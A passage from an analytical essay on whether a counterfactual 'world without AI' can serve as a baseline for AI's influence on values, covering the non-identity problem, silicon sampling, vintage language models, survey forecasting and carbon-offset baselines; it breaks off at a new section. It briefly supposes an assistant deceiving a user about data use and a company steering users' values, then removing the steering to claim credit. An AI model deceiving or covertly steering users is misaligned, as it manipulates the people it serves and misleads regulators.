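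A few philosophers conclude that choices of this kind are not wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, David Boonin thinks this seems so hard to believe because a low quality of life usually means that someone has become worse off. He thinks we carry that association over to the unusual cases where no one has.

Parfit rejects their conclusion. He imagines a community that uses up its resources, which makes life slightly better for three centuries and much worse for many centuries afterwards. Nobody in those later centuries is worse off than they would have been, yet he finds it very implausible that there is no reason to conserve. He suggests that when a choice changes who will exist but not how many people, the outcome is bad if the people who exist have worse lives than those who would have existed instead.

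Parfit also thinks it makes no difference whether the people who lose out would have existed anyway. In his example, one medical programme would treat pregnant women, preventing a handicap in 1,000 children a year. Another would advise women to delay conception for two months, so that 1,000 different children would be born without the handicap. He judges the two programmes equally worthwhile. If he is right, AI's effects on Rosa's generation matter as much as its effects on Maya's, even though only Maya could say that AI made her worse off.

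This gives critics of AI a way to object on behalf of later generations, but they would need to show that the public of 2102 has worse lives than the public that would have existed without AI. The figures of 60 and 52 percent don't show that. Someone would have to judge which values make for better lives, and the no-AI baseline was attractive partly because it seemed to avoid that judgement. Parfit's principle also doesn't cover cases where AI changes how many people are born.

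The claim about authority depends on why the values of people who don't exist should bind those who do. In 2036, Maya might give weight to the views she would have held without her assistant because they would have been hers, but the 52 percent in 2102 is an estimate of the opinions of people who never lived. A public doesn't normally defer even to the opinions of real people in a neighbouring country.

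If the values of people in the counterfactual society deserve authority because they would have formed without pressure from a few powerful companies, then real people who reach their views without such pressure have an equally good claim. The counterfactual society would at most provide evidence about what people tend to conclude when left alone.

Rosa also had no earlier values for AI to displace. Her grandparents may have a stronger complaint, since they hoped to pass on a way of life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that we owe respect to valuable goods that earlier generations left us, and should not deliberately destroy the practices that people's long-term projects depend on. That could be a reason to preserve medical confidentiality, for example. But this duty is to people who really lived, and it doesn't entitle them to decide what their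 grandchildren think.

### Claims for reparations

Demands for reparations face the same difficulty. Sher (2005), in *Transgenerational Compensation*, begins with the common belief that people today are owed compensation for old wrongs such as the slave trade. Many people also believe that compensation should make someone as well off as they would have been without the wrong. But without the slave trade, the descendants of its victims would never have been born. Christopher Morris discussed in 1984 how this problem limits the correction of past wrongs.

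*The Inheritance-Based Claim to Reparations* accepts that slavery did not harm the descendants of slaves. Herstein (2009), in *Historic Injustice, Group Membership and Harm to Individuals*, finds that conclusion both wrong and offensive, but agrees that people who demand reparations have to answer the argument for it. Their answers could also help someone who objects to AI's influence on later generations.

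### Wrongs against people who already exist

According to Cohen's *Compensation for Historic Injustices* (2009), Bernard Boxill and George Sher argue that wrongdoers owe their victims reparation and commit a further wrong if they fail to provide it. This further wrong can harm a child who already exists. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a government fails to protect the civil rights of a couple, Tom and Beulah, or to compensate them for earlier harms, so their daughter Eulah grows up in worse conditions. Eulah can complain about what the government failed to do after her conception, regardless of which earlier events were necessary for her birth.

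If Eulah's complaint concerns only the later failures, it is no longer about slavery itself. Lambrecht (2024) points out that the non-identity problem arises only if reparations must be for a past wrong, a requirement many theorists want to keep. *On Compensation and Return* (2011) criticises Sher's argument and argues for distinguishing compensation from restitution, the return of what someone took.

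The argument applies to AI when a company has wronged someone. Suppose a company's AI assistant deceives Ana in 2028 about what companies do with her data, and her son Leo is born in 2031. The company owes Ana a correction, and its silence after Leo's birth affects a child who already exists. To assess his complaint, researchers would compare his upbringing with one in which the company had told Ana the truth, rather than with a world without AI.

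But a correction may not restore values the way a late payment can restore money. Similarly, a later warning did not undo the effect of biased writing suggestions. If the deception lowered Ana's attachment to privacy by 10 points and a correction in 2031 would have restored only 2, Leo can complain only about how those 2 points would have changed his upbringing. A grandchild's complaint would probably be smaller still. In an earlier essay, Sher (2004) asks whether redress is due for wrongs committed ten or twenty generations ago.

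The argument also applies only if someone was wronged in the first place. If an honest assistant changed Leo's mother's mind, the argument gives him no grounds for complaint, however far the result is from a no-AI baseline.

### Harm measured against a threshold

Seana Shiffrin, Elizabeth Harman and Lukas Meyer are among the philosophers who define harm without requiring that the victim be worse off than they would have been. Let *W* be a person's well-being and *T* the level below which nobody should fall. The usual test and the threshold test are then

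comparative harm: *W* with the act < *W* without the act

threshold harm: *W* with the act < *T*

If Rosa would not have existed without the act, the comparative test has nothing to compare her actual state with. The threshold test still works. Its full definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also requires that the person would not have been in the bad state without the agent's action, but Rosa meets that condition trivially, because she would not have been in any state.

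One objection is that people who are glad to exist might waive their complaint. Parfit recalls that when a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a man whose mother had been 14 when he was born wrote an angry letter to *The Times*, saying that his early years had been hard but his life was well worth living. If we told him that his mother had violated his right to a good start, he could say that he waived that right. Defenders of the threshold reply that someone can be glad to exist and still have a legitimate complaint about the conditions in which they were born.

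The threshold test also misses some obvious harms. If a thief steals a convertible from the owner of a mansion, the owner stays far above any plausible threshold. The encyclopedia therefore favours a combined test, which counts an act as harmful if it meets either definition.

For values, the threshold could describe the conditions in which people form their opinions. It might require that they know the main alternatives, can find accurate information and can change their minds without losing their friends. If Rosa has only ever had moral advice from one company's assistant, she may fall below the threshold, whatever people in a society without AI would have thought. Researchers could check this by studying her and her contemporaries.

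Someone would still have to justify the threshold, and anyone who sets it in 2102 will have grown up with AI. The test also does not count the 8-point gap if everyone is above the threshold. A society could lose much of its independent press without anyone falling below the threshold, and under the combined test that loss would harm only people who would have existed anyway.

### Communities that outlive their members

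Herstein replies that a people can remain the same people while its members change, so an old wrong can still harm it generations later. Some members are so attached to the group that belonging to it is part of who they are. Herstein argues that harm to the group is itself a harm to them, which the benefit of existing can't offset. Herstein calls this "constitutive harm" and claims only that the non-identity argument overlooks it, not that the argument is mistaken.

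The same church or nation could likewise exist in 2102 with or without AI, even if the two versions had no members in common. We can then ask what that same church would have taught without AI. This reply supports the claim about authority more than the others do, because members who already feel bound by their church's traditions have a reason to care how those traditions would have developed.

It gives no such reason to people without that attachment, and a national majority could use it to overrule dissenters by appealing to what the nation would have valued. People would also have to agree on what makes a group the same group. If continuous institutions are enough, the group's survival doesn't show which values properly belong to it, but if certain values are essential, losing them may end the group instead of harming it.

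According to *Legacies of Historical Injustice*, David Heyd denies that appealing to groups avoids the non-identity problem. Groups, like individuals, can owe their existence to the event in question. By 2102, people who learned from the same assistant as children might regard themselves as a community with its own traditions. A world without AI would not show what that community would otherwise have valued, because it would never have formed.

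## Whether language models can estimate opinion in a world without AI

The adults of 2036 are nearly the same people with or without chatbots, so we can sensibly ask how they would have answered the privacy question if no company had released chatbots. Nobody can survey them in that world, but a language model can produce survey answers from descriptions of people alone. Researchers already use this method, called silicon sampling, to imitate real surveys.

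A researcher first writes a description of a respondent, such as a 52-year-old nurse in Ohio who votes Republican. The model receives the description along with a survey question and picks one of the answers. The researcher repeats this for thousands of descriptions, gives each simulated respondent a weight so that every group counts in proportion to its real size, and adds up the answers:

estimated share = Σ (*wᵢ* × *aᵢ*) / Σ *wᵢ*

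Here *wᵢ* is the weight of respondent *i*, and *aᵢ* is 1 if that respondent accepts the privacy trade and 0 if not. Suppose 300 of 500 younger respondents (60 percent) and 200 of 500 older ones (40 percent) accept it. The unweighted estimate is 50 percent. If younger people make up 60 percent of the real public, the weighted estimate is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52 percent.

To estimate a no-AI baseline, the researcher would add to each description that no company ever released a public chatbot. The weighting is ordinary survey practice, but it is doubtful whether this addition changes the model's answers as the real absence of chatbots would have changed people's. An economist who simulates prices without a cartel can at least write down how the companies are assumed to compete. The researcher cannot do the same for a language model, because its assumptions are spread over billions of numbers.

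### How well simulated respondents match real ones

Argyle and colleagues proposed the method in *Out of One, Many* (2022). They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, descriptions of real participants in the American National Election Studies and had it answer as those people. According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), the simulated and real answers correlated at 0.90 to 0.94.

Later studies were less encouraging. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer as different personas. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) conclude from such work that models represent some groups less accurately than others, even when given a description of the group, and that the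 models' answers vary too little within each group.

Too little variation in simulated ratings can make an estimate wrong even if the average is right. Suppose people rate their attachment to privacy in whole numbers from 0 to 10, and those below 4 accept the trade. If real ratings are spread evenly over the scale, 36 percent of people accept. If every simulated rating is 4, 5 or 6, the average can still be 5, but nobody accepts.

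Richer descriptions may help. Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans, built a simulated respondent from each interview, and used it to predict the person's answers to other surveys. But *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) notes that Park and colleagues acknowledge such respondents can get individual answers right and still misrepresent which opinions go together. If 60 percent of people accept the trade and 50 percent trust technology companies, anywhere from 10 to 50 percent may do both. To estimate how acceptance would fall if trust fell, a researcher needs that overlap as well as the two totals.

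Newer models still make large errors. For Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answer nearly 300 questions as "digital twins" of people who had just taken the same surveys. According to Pew's *Methodology* (2026), each twin's description included 71 of the person's answers to an earlier political survey, as well as their age, income, religious attendance and past votes. The twins' results differed from the real survey results by 12 percentage points on average, and by more than 15 points on about 28 percent of questions. Each survey had thousands of twins, so adding more would hardly have reduced the errors.

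The twins' answers were also far too uniform. About 98 percent of them were that China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, a view that 42 percent of real adults hold, according to Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026).

Changes over time matter most for a baseline, and the twins also tracked these badly. Between January and April 2026, real approval of President Donald Trump fell from 37 to 34 percent, while the twins' estimate was 46 percent both times. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026) reports that the average error was also 12 points on the more than 120 questions repeated from earlier surveys, regardless of how much opinion had changed.

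These figures may overstate the error for a no-AI baseline, which needs only a national percentage. Pew's researchers simulated individuals to see where the simulations went wrong, but they note that asking a model directly for the percentage is generally more accurate. They also ran the model on a low reasoning setting, and newer models may do better.

Other recent results are mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method that ranked personal-care products by people's intention to buy them almost as consistently as repeated human surveys do. It also cites a European test in which simulated national averages had a median correlation of only 0.52 with the real ones, even after researchers told the model each respondent's country.

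*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's choice between two life stories predicts a person's choice better than another person's choice does. A model can achieve this just by picking the more popular life. If 70 percent of people prefer one life, a model that always picks it matches a random person 70 percent of the time, while two random people match only 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

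### Models that have never read about chatbots

Current language models are trained on years of text about chatbots, some of it written by chatbots. Telling a model to ignore that text is not enough to make it answer as if AI did not exist. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) note in *Time Machine Experiments* that a modern model told to answer as if it were an earlier date still draws on later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly related to the question.

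The alternative is to train a new model only on text from before a chosen cutoff date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) call such models "vintage" in *Introducing talkie*. The table gives their size in parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) and the amount of training text in tokens (words or parts of words).

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
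| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, mostly books |
| Ranke-4B | Several, from 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| Talkie | End of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, patents and case law |
| TiMaGPT | Each year from 2011 to 2022 | About 0.1 billion | Wikipedia and news |
| ChronoGPT and similar series | Each year from about 2000 to 2024 | Up to 4 billion | About 100 billion tokens per year |

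The last two rows are the most useful here. They draw on *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) and *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026). Researchers built these series so that they could test financial forecasts with a model whose training data did not include the outcome. A 2022 cutoff suits the world without public chatbots, but the world without machine learning would need a much earlier cutoff.

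To check a cutoff, researchers measure how much a description of an event surprises the model:

surprise = −log₂ *P*(text) / length of the text in bytes

Luo and colleagues, who built TypewriterLM, tested language models on descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. A description scores higher when the model gives it a lower probability for its length. For example, a 100-byte description scores 1 if its probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and 1.5 if its probability is 2⁻¹⁵⁰. The historical models' scores were higher for events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's scores stayed fairly flat.

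Later knowledge can still leak in through misdated documents or modern introductions to old books. Levine and colleagues report that Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, although its training text should end in 1930. Leaks would be harder to notice with a 2022 cutoff, since a web page from 2021 may contain a paragraph that someone added in 2024.

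Vintage models are also weaker than modern ones. On a test of easy school science questions, Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM answered 43 percent correctly and Talkie 56 percent, compared with 77 percent for a modern model with 4 billion parameters. Some of the gap comes from questions that would have made no sense when the vintage models' training text was written. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of Talkie, with the same design but on text from the web, and found that removing such questions roughly halved the difference between the two.

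Even a perfect cutoff would leave two problems. First, a model learns from people who publish, who are not a random sample of the public. Nearly 98 percent of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's library. Yakura and colleagues therefore warn that talking with a historical model does not establish what people of its period believed.

The other problem is that the model's text stops in 2022 and the question concerns 2036. People were writing about AI before 2022, so the model may predict that chatbots will spread. Suppose it gives this a 70 percent chance, and predicts that acceptance of the trade will be 60 percent with chatbots and 52 percent without them. Its forecast for 2036 will be 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 52 = 57.6 percent, which matches neither world. The researcher still has to tell the model to assume that chatbots never came, and then rely on its prediction of what would follow.

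A vintage model may also influence the people who use it. Yakura and colleagues had 240 participants guess how either Talkie or a current OpenAI model would judge moral situations. Those who guessed Talkie's judgments became less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral than people today. A convincing simulation of a society without AI could likewise change what people think of that society, even if the simulation were inaccurate.

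### Forecasting from earlier surveys

A more direct approach is to extrapolate survey trends from before AI. The General Social Survey has asked Americans about their opinions since 1972, which gives forecasters a long record.

Kim and Lee used a language model to fill gaps in past survey data. The language model represents the meaning of each question, and they combined it with a smaller model that learns from real answers what each respondent and each survey year was like. The combination estimated opinion well for years when a question was left out of the survey, but only modestly well for questions that had never been on it. Estimating opinion in a 2036 without chatbots is harder than filling in a missing year, because people surveyed in that year answered other questions that the model can learn from, and a 2036 without chatbots has no respondents.

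In *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, survey results up to 2010 and asked it to predict the 2024 results for 16 questions. The model's average error was 6.4 points, compared with 9.2 for repeating the 2010 figure.

The model's training text ended in September 2021, so it could not have included the 2024 answers. But it could have included reports on the surveys taken between 2010 and that date, which means this was not a true 14-year forecast. The five questions below, for which Ghenis also gives 2018 results, show how much those reports could matter.

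| Answer | 2010 | 2018 | Forecast for 2024 | Actual 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex before marriage is not wrong at all | 53% | 62% | 56% | 65% |
| The country spends too little on racial issues | 34% | 56% | 37% | 51% |
| Abortion should be available for any reason | 44% | 50% | 46% | 60% |
| Favours gun permits | 74% | 72% | 72% | 70% |
| Opposes the death penalty | 32% | 37% | 30% | 40% |

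On these five questions the model's average error was 9.8 points. Repeating the 2010 figures would have given an error of 11.4, and repeating the 2018 figures only 4.6. The forecasts are mostly close to the 2010 figures, so the model probably recalled little about these questions. But knowing a later survey reduces the error so much that a few recalled figures among the other 11 questions could account for the model's lead over the naive rule.

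Ghenis also ran a cleaner test with GPT-4o, whose training text ended in October 2023, before the 2024 survey began. The share of Americans who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations had risen from 13 percent in 1990 to 62 percent in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69 percent for 2024, with a 90 percent range of 66 to 72, but the actual figure was 55 percent. Repeating the 2021 figure would have halved the error. Some of the fall may be due to the survey's move from face-to-face interviews to the web, but anyone forecasting opinion in 2036 would have to account for such changes too.

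### How large an effect a forecast could detect

Researchers cannot use a 2036 survey to check a forecast of opinion in a world without AI, because the survey would come from a world with AI. They can test a forecasting method only on years before AI spread, and even 2024 is late for this. If a forecast without AI misses the 2024 result, the method may be inaccurate, or chatbots may have already changed people's opinions.

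Researchers could run a cleaner test by training a model on text up to 2008 and having it forecast the 2022 survey, also 14 years ahead. The series with yearly cutoffs make this possible, and researchers could repeat the test from 2000 to 2014 and from 2004 to 2018. Because these periods overlap, the three tests would provide much less evidence than three independent ones.

The error in such tests limits how small an effect of AI a forecast could reveal. The table assumes that errors follow a bell curve centred on zero and shows how often a forecast would miss by at least a given amount even if AI had no effect.

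| Gap between forecast and survey | Chance of so large a miss if the average error is 6 points | If it is 12 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 points | 69% | 84% |
| 8 points | 29% | 59% |
| 15 points | 5% | 32% |

If the forecast's average error is 6 points, close to what Ghenis found, a 3-point effect on acceptance of the privacy trade would be undetectable, because the forecast would be off by at least that much more often than not. A 15-point gap would be real evidence that something had changed opinion, but not necessarily AI, since a war or a data scandal after 2022 could also have caused it. If the average error is 12 points, as in Pew's surveys, even a 15-point gap would be weak evidence.

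Averaging forecasts over many questions would help only if their errors were unrelated. Ghenis's forecasts were on average 4.4 points below the actual figures, mostly because the model underestimated how much more liberal opinion would become. Someone who used these forecasts as a no-AI baseline might have concluded that AI had made Americans more liberal.

### An AI company's estimate of its own influence

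An AI company might use its own model to estimate what share of people would have accepted the privacy trade without its assistants. But the model has learned from text by people whom the assistants influenced. If 60 percent of people actually accept the trade, and that influence raises the model's estimate from 52 to 58 percent, the assistants' apparent effect falls from 8 points to 2. The more the assistants influenced what people wrote, the smaller their effect appears, even if everyone at the company is honest.

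The company also decides how to train the model's style of answering and which version to use, and these choices affect the estimate. Pew repeated some questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Its simulated public held more extreme opinions than the real public, while Claude's held more moderate ones. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) shows that the two models were also accurate on different questions. Pew did not test whether either model's errors favoured its maker, but a company can choose among baselines by choosing among models, and it has a reason to prefer a baseline close to the observed 60 percent.

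One reply is to use a model with an early cutoff and open weights, which anyone can download and run. The cutoff excludes text that assistants influenced. Open weights let a rival team change the descriptions or the wording of the question and see whether the estimate moves from 52 to 58. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* offers both Talkie and its modern twin for download, and Luo and colleagues have released their training data as well.

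This reduces the problem considerably, but AI companies can still influence a vintage model. To make Talkie conversational, Levine and colleagues had Claude grade its answers and trained it on conversations with Claude. They acknowledge that this makes its behaviour less true to its period, and that an earlier version started answering in the bullet-point style of modern web articles. Anthropic also supported the project. None of this shows that Talkie's opinions lean toward Anthropic's interests, and few people would expect a model with a 1930 cutoff to express opinions on data collection. A model with a 2022 cutoff would express such opinions, and the same training could change them.

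Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM, allowing only answers made up of words from a historical source and a short list of function words. But Claude wrote the questions for 1,000 of those answers, which people then reviewed. Researchers could avoid this step by using the model before conversational training. It can then only continue a text, but that is enough to complete a sentence about a survey's result.

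Ordinary statistics provides an independent check, because a straight line through past survey results doesn't depend on any company's choices about style or training text. Ku (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, compared language models with a random forest, a standard statistical method that learns from other people's answers, on individual answers to a Taiwanese election survey. The language models predicted 52 percent of the answers to unseen questions correctly, 6 percentage points fewer than the random forest. A random forest can't be trained on answers from a 2036 without chatbots, because there are none, but the comparison shows that language models are not automatically more accurate than statistical methods.

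A straight line can also mislead. A line through the 2010 and 2021 figures for acceptance of same-sex relations gives 67 percent for 2024, an error nearly as large as GPT-4o's. Over longer periods, the result also depends on the starting year. A line from 1973 through 2021 reaches 77 percent by 2035, while one starting in 2010 reaches 87 percent. An analyst with an interest in the result could pick the line that suits them, but anyone with the survey data can see that choice and redo the calculation. If a language model cannot predict past surveys better than a straight line, there is little reason to accept the extra risk of hidden influence.

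### What would make an estimate credible

The most persuasive result would come from models with several cutoffs that forecast surveys up to 2022 over the full 14 years. The researchers would choose the questions before seeing any forecasts, and the tests would include reversals as well as steady trends. The models would have to beat both the naive rule and the straight line. Teams with no stake in AI companies would also need to get similar results with different models.

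The average error would also have to be small relative to the effect being measured. Detecting an 8-point effect as reliably as a 15-point effect can be detected with a 6-point error would require an average error of about 3 points, and detecting a 3-point effect would require about 1 point. The forecasts' stated uncertainty would also have to be accurate. In Ghenis's tests, ranges meant to contain the true figure 90 percent of the time did so only about half the time or less.

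Success on past surveys would still not show that a model can reason about the absence of AI. Researchers could test this on a small scale when an AI feature is released in one region before others. The model would forecast opinion in the first region as if the feature had not arrived, and researchers would compare the forecast with a difference-in-differences estimate. If the model repeatedly came within a point or two of that estimate, its estimates for short periods and single features would deserve some trust. A 14-year estimate for a whole country would still be an extrapolation from those cases.

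## What carbon offsets show about baselines drawn by interested parties

For about two decades, sellers of carbon credits have had an interest in how their baselines come out, much as AI companies do. Researchers have since checked many of those baselines.

A carbon credit, or offset, represents one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project has removed from the air or kept out of it. The basic calculation is

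credits = baseline emissions − actual emissions

Baseline emissions are those that would have occurred without the carbon offset project. The project must cut emissions below that level, a requirement known as additionality. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) describes an additional activity as one that would not have happened without the income from credits.

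Suppose a developer predicts that a forest will lose 1,000 hectares over ten years unless someone protects it. The forest loses 250 hectares, so the project gets credit for saving 750. Researchers later find that similar unprotected forests lost 300 hectares over the same ten years, which suggests that the project saved about 50.

| Source of the baseline | Baseline loss | Actual loss | Hectares saved | Credits at 400 tonnes a hectare |
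| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's prediction | 1,000 | 250 | 750 | 300,000 |
| Comparison forests | 300 | 250 | 50 | 20,000 |

If an airline buys all the credits instead of cutting its own emissions by 300,000 tonnes, the air ends up with 280,000 tonnes more carbon dioxide. Adding another 100 hectares to the predicted loss would earn the developer 40,000 more credits without saving any more trees.

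### Checking the forest baselines

In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (2023), West, Wunder and colleagues examined 27 projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries. They compared each site with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of unprotected areas that had lost forest at a similar rate before the project began. For example, they could match a site that had lost 3 percent of its forest by giving three-quarters of the weight to an area that had lost 2 percent and a quarter to one that had lost 6 percent. The mix's later losses served as the baseline.

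Six of the 26 sites with an acceptable match showed some evidence of reduced deforestation. Eighteen projects had published enough information to compare credits. Their developers' baselines implied up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the synthetic controls supported only 5.5 million, or about 6 percent.

West and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. Developers may have honestly expected alarming past trends to continue. The rules also tended to fix baselines for ten years, which discouraged updates when conditions changed. And some developers may have inflated their baselines to sell more credits. Under the first two explanations, a baseline can favour the party that draws it even if nobody cheats.

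Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) object in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* that many of West and colleagues' comparison areas were unsuitable. One project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo protects dense rainforest in a logging concession. Three of its four comparison areas were mostly savanna, the fourth was over 600 kilometres away, and none was in a logging concession. Some sites in Peru and Colombia had comparison areas on the other side of the Andes. If the protected forests were in more danger than their comparison areas, the projects saved more forest than West and colleagues found.

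The critics also object to the satellite map. Suppose it detects a share *D* of real deforestation and wrongly marks a share *F* of the standing forest as cleared. If both shares are the same in the project and the comparison area, then

measured difference = true difference × (*D* − *F*)

A study of drier parts of Africa found a *D* of 0.19 and an *F* of 0.08, so the map would show only 11 percent of what a project there had saved. For wet tropical forest, the mapmakers report 0.83 and 0.002, so the map would show 83 percent. Mitchard and colleagues also found calculation errors. Correcting these raises the share of sound credits from 6.1 to 9.8 percent, so most of the gap remains unless the other objections explain it.

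One of the critics belonged to an advisory group at Verra, which certifies these projects. Verra objected that the comparisons ignored forest type and farming practices, and that the study covered only about a quarter of its registered projects. Verra has a stake in the outcome, but savanna is still a poor comparison for rainforest.

Two studies from 2026 test these objections. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combines six evaluations of 44 projects. West is a co-author and the team produced one of the six evaluations, so the team isn't neutral either. On average across the evaluations, 36 projects had reduced deforestation, though the reduction was statistically significant for only 12. Together the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported. Without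 the nine projects that issued the most credits, the ratio falls to about 4.

Swinfield and colleagues also compared a global satellite map with the maps that 36 projects had commissioned. Inside the project areas, the median deforestation rate was 0.26 percent a year on the global map and 0.17 percent on the projects' maps. This counts against the claim that global maps miss deforestation that the projects' maps detect. But the projects had rarely reported deforestation in their reference areas, the places they used to predict losses, so the researchers couldn't make the same comparison there.

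The reference areas were easier to reach and less forested than the projects, two traits that usually go with faster deforestation. Swinfield and colleagues attribute much of the excess to the choice of these areas and even more to the models that turned past losses into predictions, but stress that the split is uncertain. Developers could choose among several approved methods, and for most projects another method or other settings would have given a more credible figure.

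The remaining objection is that researchers can't measure every local threat. *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* (Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strong a hidden threat would have to be to justify the projects' claims. It covers the 23 projects with the necessary data, which together claimed 3.9 times as much avoided deforestation as the researchers estimated. The strongest factor the researchers could measure was travel time to the nearest town.

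| Strength of the hidden threat | Projects whose claims it could justify |
| --- | --- |
| No hidden threat | 5 of 23 |
| As strong as travel time | 10 of 23 |
| Twice as strong | 15 of 23 |
| Three times as strong | 17 of 23 |

Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues know of no factor even twice as strong as travel time. The objection may hold for some projects, but it is unlikely to explain the whole excess.

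Estimates for a single project remain rough. Probst and colleagues compared two teams' separate evaluations of 26 projects. One team's results implied that 10.5 percent of the credits were sound and the other's implied 18.5 percent, and their project-by-project results correlated only moderately (0.4). Independent researchers can therefore show that a set of baselines was much too high, but not exactly what any one of them should have been.

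### Official baselines and subsidised wind farms

In California, a regulator sets the rules for the baseline, which for most projects depends on the average carbon in the region's forests. A landowner can't change the average but can choose which land to enrol. Suppose the regional average is 100 tonnes a hectare, and one kind of forest naturally holds 130. A landowner who enrols that kind of forest can earn credits for 30 tonnes a hectare without changing anything.

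Badgley and colleagues found this kind of selection among 72 Californian projects. According to *Using remote sensing to quantify the additional climate benefits*, the selection led to projects being over-credited by nearly 30 percent on average. So even an official baseline can favour sellers if they choose which projects to compare with it.

For a wind farm, the main uncertainty is whether investors would have built it without offset credits. Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do carbon offsets offset carbon?*, studied more than 1,000 wind farms in India, some of which sold credits through the United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism, the world's largest offset programme. They looked for farms that earned credits even though investors had built less attractive ones without credits, such as farms in less windy places or further from the grid. Since investors built the less attractive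 farms without credits, they would very probably have built the better ones without credits too. At least 52 percent of the approved offsets went to such farms.

The London School of Economics calculates that if the same rate held across the whole programme, it could have added 6.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, though this is a long extrapolation from one technology in one country.

Probst and colleagues cover more kinds of project, combining 14 studies of 2,346 projects that account for about a fifth of all credits issued. They estimate that less than 16 percent of those credits represent real emissions reductions.

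| Project type | Share of credits that represent real reductions |
| --- | --- |
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas | 68% |
| Avoiding deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF₆, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | No significant reduction found |
| Forest management in the United States | No significant reduction found |

They counted the last two as zero. This may be slightly harsh, because a study can fail to detect a small effect that exists.

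### Making more gas in order to destroy it

HFC-23 is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, and it warms the climate so strongly that destroying one tonne earns thousands of credits. Suppose a tonne earns 10,000 credits worth $5 each and costs $5,000 to destroy. The factory profits by $45,000 on every tonne it destroys, so it has a reason to produce more HFC-23.

Factories appear to have responded to this incentive. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that total HCFC-22 production seemed to depend mainly on the crediting rules. Probst and colleagues report that two plants generated less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) found that waste gas at chemical plants in Russia rose abruptly once producing more of it earned more credits.

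These factories changed the facts that went into the baseline, whereas a forest developer who predicts too much clearing changes only the estimate. AI companies could have a similar incentive if a regulator rewarded them for reducing their influence on values. A company could release an assistant whose steering raises users' acceptance of the privacy trade by 10 points, then remove the steering a year later and claim credit for the improvement.

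The programme's board eventually revised its method for HFC-23. Most plants never applied the new version, because demand had fallen and they had stopped issuing credits, so the revision was barely tested.

### What reformers have changed

One reform stops developers from setting their own baselines. Two newer sets of forest rules, VM0048 and ART TREES, use as the baseline the average rate of deforestation across a whole jurisdiction over five or six years. Data providers with no direct stake in the number of credits do the analysis. Swinfield and colleagues call this a substantial improvement, but the rules still assume that past deforestation predicts future deforestation. In jurisdictions without a project, actual deforestation has differed from such predictions by as much as 100 percent. A government might also enrol when it expects deforestation to slow, much as Californian landowners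 enrolled forests that already held more carbon.

A second reform is to calculate the baseline afterwards, from what happened in comparison areas. In the invented example, the baseline would be 300 hectares instead of 1,000, and the project would earn credits for 50 hectares. Some rules for planting trees and managing existing forests now work this way, but the rules for avoiding deforestation do not yet. West and colleagues point out that someone could deliberately damage the comparison areas to make a project look better, and that a long project may run out of suitable comparison areas.

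A third reform deliberately sets the baseline low. If comparison forests lost 300 hectares, the rules might use 270, so that a project that lost 250 earns credits for 20 hectares instead of 50. Schneider proposed a strict benchmark of this kind for HFC-23, and the rules of the Paris Agreement's Article 6.4 mechanism also call for baselines below business as usual. A low baseline limits the damage from an uncertain estimate, but it gives some good projects too few credits. It helps less with projects that would have happened anyway. A wind farm that needed no subsidy deserves no credits, but with a baseline 10 percent lower it still earns up to 90 percent of the credits it would have earned otherwise. VoxDev warns that trading under Article 6 follows rules similar to those of the Clean Development Mechanism and could repeat its problems.

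There is little evidence yet on how well the new forest rules work. In April 2026, the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* reported that certifiers had largely phased out the old methods but had not fully introduced their replacements.

### Who gains from each baseline for values

A forest developer almost always gains from a higher baseline, but in disputes about values, which baseline helps a party depends on what it wants to prove. The invented figures below show what several parties might want the public to believe about 2036, when 60 percent actually accept the privacy trade.

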